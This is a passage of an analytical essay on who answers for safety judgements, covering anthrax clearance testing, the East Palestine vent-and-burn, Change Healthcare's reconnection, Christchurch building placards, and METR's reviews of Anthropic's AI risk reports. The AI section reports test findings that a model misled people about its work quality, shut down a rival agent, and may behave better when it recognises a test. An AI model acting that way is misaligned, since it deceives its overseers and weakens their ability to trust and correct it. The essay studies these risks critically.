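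Yet "no growth" is less strict than it seems, because it specifies the sample results but not how the samples are taken. As with the cattle herds, a clean set of samples supports only an upper bound on contamination, which depends on the number of samples and how much each would detect. A building owner could make the rule easier to pass by taking fewer samples or using a worse swab.

A swab test can lose spores at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that a swab picks up one spore in five, the laboratory washes half of those off the swab, and half of the washed-off spores grow. Only 5 percent of the spores on the surface would then produce a colony. If a desk had 20 spores on it, the chance that none would produce a colony and the desk would pass would be 0.95^20, or about 36 percent.

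GAO's *Anthrax Detection* (2005) examined how three federal agencies had searched 286 postal facilities for contamination. The search took place before any clean-up, but it used the same kinds of swab and wipe as clearance testing. The auditors split the process into five steps: choosing where to sample, collecting the samples, transporting them, extracting the spores from the sample material, and analysing the extract. Nobody had validated any of these steps for anthrax inside buildings, that is, measured its performance in trials and certified that it was good enough. In 2001 the agencies had little basis for preferring one method to another, and did not know how much contamination a negative result could miss.

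Twenty-three facilities tested positive, and two of those had tested negative at first. At the mail centre in Wallingford, Connecticut, only the fourth round of testing found anthrax. If testing had stopped after the third, Wallingford would have been counted among the 263 facilities that tested negative. The first rounds there relied on swabs, and the Postal Service generally used dry ones, which GAO ranks as the least effective method.

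GAO also objected that the agencies had sampled mainly where they expected to find anthrax, such as around the sorting machines. It wanted random sampling, as in the cattle survey, so that a run of negative results could support a stated level of confidence. The agencies had chosen targeted sampling because CDC needed to find contamination quickly so that doctors could decide who should have antibiotics, and because the Postal Service could not collect more samples than the laboratories could analyse.

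GAO conceded that expert judgement can work when investigators have definite information about the source. They had more of that information for a building such as Brentwood after fumigation, where earlier tests had mapped the contamination, than for a distant post office that might have received one dusty envelope. The criticism is therefore most serious for facilities that went uncleaned because nobody found contamination in them.

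CDC told GAO that people had said at the time that a negative result did not prove a building was clean. But a caveat in a laboratory report is easily lost when a manager tells the staff that the tests came back negative. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security take charge of validating the methods. According to CIDRAP's *GAO questions anthrax detection methods*, the department replied that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was mainly responsible for recovery plans and the health department for the public health response. More than three years after the attacks, the agencies were still discussing who should find out how well the swabs worked.

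The National Research Council committee tried to prepare for the next attack. It defined a *standard* as something everyone should follow so that scientific methods and measurements are the same nationwide, and a *policy* as a general course of action. It recommended including a risk assessment in the process of reaching a "socially acceptable" standard for clean-up. It also proposed that each building have a working group of people who know the building well, but recognised that these groups might lack the expertise to judge sampling and decontamination.

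A later plan, *The national framework and consequence management guidance following a biological attack*, refers to "consensus and risk-derived clearance goals" and divides the response into six phases, with flowcharts for each. A goal set by consensus depends on who takes part. Choosing a goal was easier after 2001 because hardly anybody would have argued publicly for leaving any spores behind. If an attack contaminated a whole city district, requiring no growth on any sample might keep the district empty for years, and somebody would have to justify a contamination limit above zero.

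### The burning of the tank cars at East Palestine

The anthrax committees could take months. On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed and caught fire in East Palestine, a village in Ohio. Five of the derailed tank cars held vinyl chloride, a flammable, cancer-causing gas used to make PVC plastic. Vinyl chloride molecules can join into long chains, a reaction called *polymerisation*. This gives off heat, which speeds up the reaction, and the pressure in a closed tank may rise until the tank bursts.

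Keith Drabick, the village fire chief, was the incident commander, so he was responsible for deciding what to do with the tank cars. Norfolk Southern and its hazardous materials contractors had most of the relevant experience in the command post. They recommended a "vent and burn", in which explosives open holes in the tanks and the liquid runs into a trench and burns. This destroys the contents before the tank can explode, but releases toxic smoke over the surrounding area.

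The contractors relied on warning signs rather than an agreed temperature or pressure at which to act. One car was hot, and its relief valve had vented violently and then stopped, possibly because solid plastic was blocking it. Federal guidance treated a vent and burn as a last resort, but a fire chief cannot tell from that phrase which reading would show that no other option remains.

Other evidence suggested that the vinyl chloride was not polymerising. The car's temperature had peaked at about 138°F (59°C) and had since fallen to about 126°F (52°C), whereas a runaway reaction would have made it climb. Experts from OxyVinyls, which made the vinyl chloride, did not believe that polymerisation was happening. They later told investigators they were certain that it was not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024). Norfolk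 Southern and its contractors knew of the manufacturer's view, but nobody told Drabick.

Officials also learned at short notice that the contractors wanted to open all five cars, not just one as they had first understood. On 6 February Drabick was told he had 13 minutes to decide. He consulted the others in the room, including Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, and agreed. That afternoon the contractors set off the charges, and a black cloud rose over the village. Officials let residents return two days later, citing air tests by the EPA and by another contractor working for the railway.

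The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its report in June 2024. It found no sign that the vinyl chloride had polymerised and concluded that the vent and burn had been unnecessary. An overheated wheel bearing had caused the derailment, but the board found that the railway and its contractors had helped make the chemical release worse by inaccurately warning of an explosion, which created unwarranted urgency. It also concluded that Norfolk Southern had compromised the decision by withholding expert dissent from the commander.

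The governor, the first responders and the hazardous materials experts have defended themselves by saying that the information they had that day made an imminent explosion seem likely, the Los Angeles Times reports. Norfolk Southern also said that the manufacturer, OxyVinyls, had given conflicting information, and OxyVinyls's own safety data sheet warned that heat could cause polymerisation. The contractors may have honestly believed the tank was about to burst. They would also have faced fierce criticism if they had advised waiting and it had exploded.

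That excuse is much stronger for Drabick than for the contractors, because he had 13 minutes to accept or reject their advice and could hardly test it in that time. Asking, for example, "Does anyone who knows this chemical disagree?" might have changed the decision if the contractors had answered fully. An instruction agreed the day before, to keep waiting as long as the hottest car was cooling, might also have changed it. But a written threshold alone would not have been enough, because the commander would still have depended on the same contractors to give him the temperature and explain what it meant.

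The NTSB could apportion responsibility, but its investigations do not determine anyone's legal rights or liabilities, as its *Opening Statement* at the June meeting points out. Norfolk Southern had by then recorded more than $1.6 billion in charges from the derailment, including hundreds of millions for settlements, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB identifies key safety issues in Norfolk Southern’s Ohio derailment*. Those charges cover the whole disaster, so they do not measure the cost of the bad advice. But the inquiry did give the public a clear account of who had advised, who had decided and what the adviser had left out.

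### Reconnecting to Change Healthcare

At East Palestine, one commander decided whether it was safe for the whole village, but after the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, thousands of organisations each had to decide for themselves.

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurance and health services company UnitedHealth Group, passes claims, prescriptions and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers across the United States. On 21 February 2024 it discovered that criminals had encrypted its systems, and it took the systems offline. Customers cut their connections to Change because an intruder in a supplier's network may be able to reach theirs too.

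UnitedHealth soon announced that its other systems were unaffected. The American Hospital Association, the main hospital trade body, welcomed this. But its *UnitedHealth Group’s Change Healthcare’s Continued Cyberattack Impacting Health Care Providers* (2024), dated 24 February, still advised each organisation to evaluate Change's information independently and make "its own risk-based decisions", weighing the risk of connecting to the unaffected systems against the clinical and business disruption of staying disconnected.

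This advice left the decision to the organisation that would suffer if it went wrong. A small rural hospital, perhaps with one person responsible for computer security, had to assess one of the largest companies in the country by weighing two factors, with no threshold for the decision.

Staying disconnected hurt hospitals and their patients. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Testimony for Energy and Commerce Subcommittee Hearing on Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a March survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals in which 74 percent reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in authorising necessary treatment. Ninety-four percent reported financial harm, and a third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. Hospitals under that much financial pressure will tend to find a supplier's assurances convincing.

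The Nebraska Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyber Attack* told members that Change had brought Assurance, its claims preparation system, back online on 18 March and planned to restore Relay Exchange, its largest clearinghouse, the following weekend. A clearinghouse checks claims and forwards them to insurers, so a hospital that reconnected could send a claim through Relay Exchange only if the insurer had also reconnected. Each customer's decision about reconnecting therefore affected other customers.

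UnitedHealth Group published a list of the checks on the restored services:

- The security company Trend Micro scanned them before they went live, and Amazon's GuardDuty, an automated threat detector, scanned them after restoration.
- Unit 42, the incident response team of Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious activity and unauthorised behaviour.
- Change ran Tenable's software to look for known vulnerabilities.
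- Bishop Fox, which tests security by attacking its clients' systems with permission, tried to break in through the parts that face the internet.
- Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins, re-scanned the servers for Assurance and Relay Exchange and confirmed them clear before Change put them into service.

Customers could request documentation from Bishop Fox, Mandiant and UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth described such material as "third-party assurances".

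These were substantial checks by well-known firms, but each covered a different part of the danger. Bishop Fox tested whether a new attacker could get in from outside, which could not show whether the previous one was still inside. A malware scan finds what it can recognise and, like the anthrax swabs, can miss things. On this description, none of the firms undertook to tell a particular hospital that it was safe to reconnect. That would also have depended on the hospital's own defences and on how much of its network the connection could reach.

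The way Change rebuilt the services may have been better evidence of safety than the scans. It restored them from backups and, with help from Palo Alto Networks and Mandiant, rebuilt the login system on a new network, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare restores Amazon cloud services after cyberattack*. An intruder from the old network would have fewer places to hide in a new one. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress that the criminals had entered on 12 February, nine days before anyone noticed, by using stolen login details on a portal without multi-factor authentication. A careful customer would therefore have wanted to know whether the backups dated from before 12 February and whether every remote login now required multi-factor authentication.

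On 26 February 2024, five days after the attack came to light, the US standards agency NIST published version 2.0 of its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. One outcome it lists is that an organisation declares the end of recovery "based on criteria". The framework applies to organisations of every kind and leaves them to choose those criteria. It is also mainly a guide for the victim of an attack, so a hospital that relied on it would have depended on whatever criteria Change had chosen.

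In January 2025 the US health department proposed security rules that would require healthcare organisations to have written plans for restoring critical systems within 72 hours. Their suppliers would also have to tell them within 24 hours of activating an emergency plan. Faster warnings would help hospitals decide when to disconnect, but deciding when to reconnect is a different problem, and the 72-hour target could add pressure to do it early.

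If an infection had spread to a hospital through the restored connection, the hospital could have cited the assurance documents, the security firms the limits of their tests, and UnitedHealth the hospital's own decision to reconnect. Patients would have found these defences especially hard to challenge, since the documents went to customers on request. A hospital that wrote down in March 2024 which evidence it wanted, and which items it went without because it needed the money, could at least have explained its decision.

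### The green placard on the CTV Building

Engineers have a published procedure for deciding which buildings people may enter after an earthquake. It originated in California and has been in common use since the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989, according to the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute's *Post-quake Inspections Mislead Building Occupants in Christchurch* (2018). Inspectors attach a coloured placard to each building. Red means the building is unsafe, yellow means its use is restricted, and green means the inspectors found no reason to restrict it.

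On 4 September 2010, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck about 40 km west of Christchurch, New Zealand, on a previously unknown fault. Over the following months, several people looked at the six-storey Canterbury Television (CTV) Building in the city centre.

| When | Who looked | What they did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | A four-person team including a council building consent officer | Looked at the outside for obvious damage | Green placard |
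| September 2010 | A team led by a council building inspector | Made a second check | The building stayed in use |
| 29 September 2010 | David Coatsworth, a structural engineer | Inspected it visually for four hours | No evidence of structural failure; advice to examine a major wall further |
| After the aftershock of 26 December 2010 | No engineer | The property manager rang the engineering firm, which was closed for the holidays | The building stayed in use |

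On 22 February 2011 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck much closer to the city. The CTV Building collapsed within about 20 seconds and 115 people died.

The consent officer, Peter Van der Zee, had done what his superiors asked. The city called him in on 5 September, and he attended a morning briefing on rapid inspections and placards, according to a transcript from the Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission (2012), the public inquiry into the collapses. He already knew of the placard system from government publications. His instructions were to look for "obvious damage" and immediate dangers to the public, according to the Otago Daily Times' *CTV building deemed safe after 2010 quake*. He saw none from the street, so he gave the building a green placard.

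The inquiry also heard that a shortage of structural engineers had prevented a thorough assessment of the building, the broadcaster RNZ reported. Coatsworth's visit came closest to one. He had 40 years' experience and thought the building could withstand another earthquake like September's. But he had not studied its structural drawings, and nobody followed up his advice to examine the wall.

Coatsworth told the commission that he had never intended his report to suggest the building was safe to occupy, RNZ reported. He could not remember anyone asking him specifically whether it was safe, and he called "safe" a relative word. But he agreed that readers could take his finding as "code" for safe to occupy, according to the NZ Herald. The tenants had a green placard and a favourable engineer's report, and most of them would not have known that there was more to ask.

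The commission attributed the collapse mainly to the original design. It blamed David Harding for his inadequate 1986 design and criticised Alan Reay, the engineer who had let him work unsupervised (Occupational Health & Safety, *Commission Faults Designer, Engineer for Christchurch Building's Collapse*, 2012). It also found that the council should not have issued a building permit, because the design did not meet the rules of the time.

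The inspectors could therefore follow the procedure correctly and still leave people in a dangerous building. A rapid inspection compares a building with its condition before the earthquake. A strong building with no visible damage is probably still strong, but a weak one with no visible damage is still weak and gets the same colour placard. The people inside wanted to know whether the next earthquake would kill them, but the placard showed only whether September's had obviously damaged the building.

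There were good reasons for the procedure, since Christchurch had thousands of buildings to check and few engineers. If the council had closed every building until somebody had read its drawings, much of the city would have stood empty for months, mostly for no benefit. A quick look from the street is a reasonable way to find the buildings that are about to fall down. It becomes dangerous when a temporary check is treated as permanent permission to use the building, as happened here. The green placard had no expiry date, and no engineer was responsible for reviewing the design.

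The commission's terms of reference, published by Scoop, barred it from inquiring into liability but allowed it to examine errors in design, permitting and inspection. New Zealand's police investigated separately and announced in November 2017 that they would not prosecute anyone. The country has since changed the placard for a building without obvious damage from green to white, with the heading "Can be used". The white placard looks less like a promise of safety, but tenants still need to know that the inspector was looking for damage and has probably never seen the building's drawings.

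## Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

Christchurch's tenants could see the colour of a placard but not the reasoning behind it, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, publishes its reasoning in *risk reports*. A risk report is a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. The one Anthropic published on 14 August 2026 has 186 pages. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit group in Berkeley, California, reads these arguments and publishes its opinion of them. It has done so five times since October 2025, agreeing with Anthropic's rating of the risk every time but twice calling the evidence inadequate.

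### Who decides at Anthropic

A *frontier safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic adopted version 3 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering the threats, the safeguards and its own past decisions. For big advances in capabilities, the policy creates veto points within Anthropic's own governance, held by the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. On outside review, the company said only that it would "work towards a practice of" getting comprehensive, public reviews of its risk reports.

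Mowshowitz describes no step that an unfavourable review would trigger. METR's reviews could hardly have stopped a release anyway, because they came too late. When METR reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, the public had been using the model for weeks. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's two reviews of it appeared about ten and twelve weeks after the report. By then Anthropic had newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and METR had already published a summary of its pre-release tests of that model on 22 September.

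Anthropic can also rewrite the policy at any time. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, criticised the company for using version 3 to abandon an earlier commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length that the change was necessary for flexibility, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

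Amodei has a point, since a company that commits to a limit before it understands the hazard may choose the wrong one. But only the risk owner gets this flexibility, and it also writes the criterion, applies it and can amend it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) begins by listing changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to how Anthropic governs and reviews its risk reports. With this list, readers can at least ask whether a threshold changed after someone had seen the result.

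### What "low" means

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for *misalignment*, the danger that an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on ai.rud.is, lists four threats in the report. The risk ratings for two of them rose, though neither went above "low".

A year earlier, hardly anybody would have noticed the difference between "low" and "very low". In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that Anthropic's models would take harmful actions of their own accord as "very low, but not fully negligible". In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed assessment. The reviewers apparently saw no need to choose one term.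 Readers still have trouble comparing one report with the next. According to the ai.rud.is post, the rating for automated research stayed at "low" in August, but METR's review of the February report describes Anthropic's conclusion at that time as "very low".

The misalignment section is the most formal in the August report, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. In it, Anthropic supports its rating with eight numbered claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment throughout its behaviour. Another is that, if such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

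Without numbers, these phrases allow a wide range of estimates. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 1 percent chance that the misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 75 percent chance that the safeguards would contain it. The chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then 1 percent of 25 percent, or 0.25 percent. A second reader, who takes the phrases to mean 5 percent and 55 percent, gets 2.25 percent, which is nine times as high. Both interpretations are ordinary, and either reader could call the result "low".

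The word "low" also describes only the size of a risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance is low for most purposes, but if the harm were a million deaths, the expected toll would be a thousand deaths. Agreeing that the risk is low does not settle whether it is acceptable given the benefits of a new model.

Accounts differ on why the misalignment rating changed. The Japanese trade publication ITmedia, in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, attributes the change mainly to what Anthropic's models did in tests. For example, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes misled people about the quality of its work, and it shut down a rival in an experiment where several AI agents competed in a shared workspace. Anthropic had set up extreme conditions to provoke such behaviour. But Anthropic wrote that the evidence could plausibly support a rating of "very low", so the test results did not make the change necessary.

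If Anthropic chose the worse of two defensible ratings because it was unsure, it acted like a cautious laboratory applying a guard band. But a laboratory states the width of its guard band beforehand, so a customer can calculate which results would fail. Nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted from the February report how much bad behaviour would raise the rating from "very low" to "low", or from "low" to the next level.

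A rating can also turn out to have been too favourable. The second rating that got worse in August concerned known, rather than novel, chemical and biological weapons. According to the ai.rud.is post, Anthropic revised it retroactively after disclosing that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests, had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. Readers of the February report had relied on a rating based on the assumption that the filter was working.

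### The five reviews

| Date of METR's review | Subject | What METR worked from | View of the risk | View of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed that it was very low | Good enough overall, with three significant issues |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other internal material | Agreed that it was very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims weak |
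| 8 May 2026 | Automated research, February report | The report and non-public material | Agreed that it was very low | Inadequate |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Best guess was that it was low | Far from adequate |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Agreed that it was low | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

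Anthropic wrote the first report as practice for obligations it might later take on. The report examined nine ways a model could sabotage its developer or others. It relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide what it was doing on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR's review explained the scale it used to grade the claims. An issue was "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, "significant" if it made a claim meaningfully less certain but did not change the conclusion, and "critical" if it was likely to affect the conclusion. METR found no critical issues. The count fell from 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier draft of the review to 9 and 3 in the published version, largely because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime.

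So METR had a criterion for the quality of the argument, but not for how much risk was tolerable. It also suggested that Anthropic spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence had come out differently. Readers could then tell when a later discovery ought to change the rating, instead of having to wait for the next report.

By March 2026 the argument had more weaknesses. METR thought Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 might be misleading because a model can behave better when it recognises a test. METR had also found some misbehaviour, none of it severe, that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there could be more. It agreed with the rating but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

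Like the surgeon's 60 trouble-free operations, those weeks revealed no problems. That is good evidence against harms that would show up quickly and openly, but much weaker evidence against a model that misbehaves rarely or only when the stakes are high. It also cannot justify the release, because Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 was safe enough before the public had used it. METR's use of this evidence was reasonable because it was assessing how large the risk was in March, but its agreement does not show that the decision to release the model was well founded when Anthropic made it.

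The May review was harsher. It considered the risk that AI might automate research and development, including the development of better AI, and so accelerate progress beyond what anyone could manage. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so they could no longer measure how far it was from the danger level. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

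A survey of sixteen people is too small to settle much. Even if they had been a random sample of the staff and all had said that the model could not do the work, the formula for clean samples gives an upper bound of 17 percent on the share of employees who would have said it could. METR also criticised how Anthropic framed the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

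METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because, since the model's release, its own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published a second review to cover the revisions.

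The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the misalignment section of the August report. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" because they read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also gave them a lower opinion of its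 monitoring than they would have formed from the public evidence.

### Agreeing with the answer but not with the working

A reviewer can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the case for it, because a best guess is different from a level of confidence. If the factory's laboratory had measured 95 with a standard uncertainty of 40 instead of 5, the best guess would still have been below the limit of 100, but the chance of compliance would have been only about 55 percent. An honest reviewer could then write that the water probably complied but that the evidence was far from adequate to rule out a breach.

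METR's position in October was much like this. The first half of its opinion may reassure readers who want to know whether Anthropic's models are probably safe, but the second half will matter more to those who think a developer should have to rule out a catastrophe. The choice between these views depends on who has the burden of proof, and METR could not settle that for Anthropic or the public.

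METR also often agreed with Anthropic's risk ratings for reasons other than the ones Anthropic relied on most. In May it brought in its own tests and the public record, and in October it relied on the models' limited abilities. Reviewers are right to use everything they know, and it would be wrong for METR to call a risk high because Anthropic had written a poor survey. But the public then gets a favourable opinion on the current rating and an unfavourable one on the process that produced it and will produce the next.

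The reason given in the October review is also likely to stop applying. The argument that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do great harm weakens as models become more capable. Sixteen days after that review, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

### An early warning threshold

For automated research, Anthropic had published a threshold as well as a rating. Its policy refers to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which the company treats as an early warning. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

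METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, assessing whether AI R&D was accelerating at Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR estimated that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

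On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In October, METR criticised the evidence on misalignment as inadequate for "confidently ruling out" the problem. METR had chosen that standard itself, so Anthropic could answer that it had never claimed to rule the problem out. In November, METR applied a standard that Anthropic had written, which allowed it to say, as it could not have in October, that the warning level had perhaps been reached. It could also say that the risk was low without contradicting itself, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

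A published threshold also narrows the argument to points that people can investigate. One is the date, since METR measured the speed-up as of October but the report covered models up to July. Another is how much of the speed-up AI itself caused. METR was confident that larger training runs did not explain it, but Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, objects that Anthropic also uses far more computing power than before to run its models for coding, designing experiments and analysing results. Somebody also has to decide which measure of progress to use. OpenAI found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

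The dispute lacked a decision rule. Suppose for simplicity that the threshold were a doubling in speed, and that METR's figures measured exactly that. The best estimate would then be at the threshold, with a range running from well below it to well above it. Anthropic had crossed the threshold if it counts as crossed unless the developer can show otherwise, but not if someone must first show that the speed-up is more than double. METR's word "plausible" is enough under the first rule but not the second. The first rule makes more sense for an early warning, since a warning that waits for proof is not much use. Opinions differed even among METR's staff. Ajeya Cotra, who had read the report and the policy, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

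Anthropic also used the threshold in an amended securities filing a few days before METR published, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The filing disclosed that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration, which came from its voluntary safety policy. American investors can sue over materially misleading statements in such filings, so they had legal rights concerning this disclosure. It would have been much harder to give them such rights over a word like "low".

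Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the day of METR's report that many of its conclusions matched his own. He added that AI was speeding up the research but it was hard to say exactly how much, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's rivals also keep the decision for themselves. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides whether to release the model and accept any residual risk, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The framework is clear about who owns the risk. Outsiders test a model's capabilities or safeguards if OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The advisory group may also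 ask independent experts for an opinion.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives the release decision to internal governance bodies. They approve a release if they find the safety case adequate for any critical capability level the model has reached. The company may use outside evaluators when it wants more evidence of how close a model is to such a level. Neither OpenAI's text nor Google DeepMind's makes a release depend on an outsider's opinion.

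METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot exercise in which METR assessed the misalignment risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Such an exercise allows comparisons between companies, which a review of one company's argument cannot provide. But it depends on each company agreeing to take part, and it does not lead to a decision about any particular model.

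OpenAI's framework has one feature that is very useful to an evaluator. It defines levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", for each kind of risk. In the 2025 version, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems;
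- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Suppose an outside evaluator builds a well-protected simulated company network with no deliberate vulnerabilities. An OpenAI model is given only the goal of taking over the network. It succeeds without help and devises a new kind of attack in the process.

The evaluator could use the developer's own category and report that the evidence fitted Critical, without having to invent a standard or say whether the model was "safe". Anyone could then compare the test with the definition and see where the two didn't match well. For example, if nobody had been defending the simulated network, the result would be weaker evidence about real systems whose owners watch for intruders. If OpenAI had rated the model only High, the evaluator could cite the same definition to dispute that rating.

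A test of a model's capabilities works best with the safeguards switched off, so it does not examine the residual risk when they are on. At the Critical level, the 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards to match. OpenAI separately judges whether its existing safeguards are sufficient.

### Which parts of the gap are present

Anthropic writes its own argument, gives the rating in its own name and proceeds on its own authority rather than deferring to METR. If a Claude model contributed to a catastrophe, the company could not plausibly say that an outside expert had made the decision. It could say that an independent reviewer had agreed with its rating five times out of five, and METR could reply that it had twice called the evidence inadequate. Both statements would be true, as in the case of the collapsed deck, but this time an inquiry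 would know that Anthropic had decided to go ahead.

Other people may defer to METR on Anthropic's behalf. Mowshowitz titled his item on the October review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A hurried customer or politician may remember only that METR affirmed the risk is low.

METR has assessed how large the risk is and how good the argument is, but it has not said that the risk is acceptable. This meets the second condition for an accountability gap, because the evaluator's remit leaves out the decision on how much risk to accept. The omission does less damage here than it did at Brumadinho, because METR signs no certificate and a developer can sell a model without its agreement.

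The condition about standards is met for some dangers but not others. A parliamentary committee could question Anthropic about whether it had reached its threshold for accelerated research, or OpenAI about the Critical level, and make some progress quickly. On misalignment, the committee would first have to ask what "low" meant, how much confidence the company had required before using the word, and who had decided that this was enough.

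Outside review is weakest on the last part of Bovens's definition, the possibility of consequences. METR can ask questions and pass judgement, but only on the company's terms. Mother Jones notes that companies decide whether to give groups like METR access, and in October Anthropic could have blocked publication of the whole review. METR's only sanction is bad publicity. When it found the evidence inadequate in May, it expected Anthropic to change the wording of the report. Nothing in the published account of the policy required the company to collect better evidence before releasing its next model.

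## What AI evaluators can see, say and answer for

An evaluator that can penalise a developer only through bad publicity has to see something worth publishing and be free to publish it. Both depend on its agreement with the developer, which sets how long the work can last, which systems and people the evaluator can reach, who pays, and who has final say over the text. The agreement also limits what the evaluator can fairly be blamed for, just as the geologists in Bangladesh were not held responsible for the arsenic.

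### Four days with Astra

SecureBio, a non-profit, tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before the public release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received only four days. In its disclosure, SecureBio compares these figures with a guideline that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

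Suppose a team can run 30 independent trials a day to see whether a model gives a dangerous answer, and the model never does. The upper 95 percent bound on the rate of dangerous answers is about 2.5 percent after four days and about 0.5 percent after 20 days. Having less time probably hurts the quality of the trials more than it hurts their number, because a team needs time to learn how to get the best performance out of a new model and to follow up odd results.

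SecureBio's experience was not unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and that he expects this to get worse.

The 20-day guideline comes from AEF-1, a standard for the working conditions of outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it, and several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. It includes a checklist about the conditions of an evaluation and possible conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, groups its requirements under five headings:

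- enough access and resources;
- few conflicts of interest;
- control over the analysis;
- transparent methods and results;
- protection of sensitive information.

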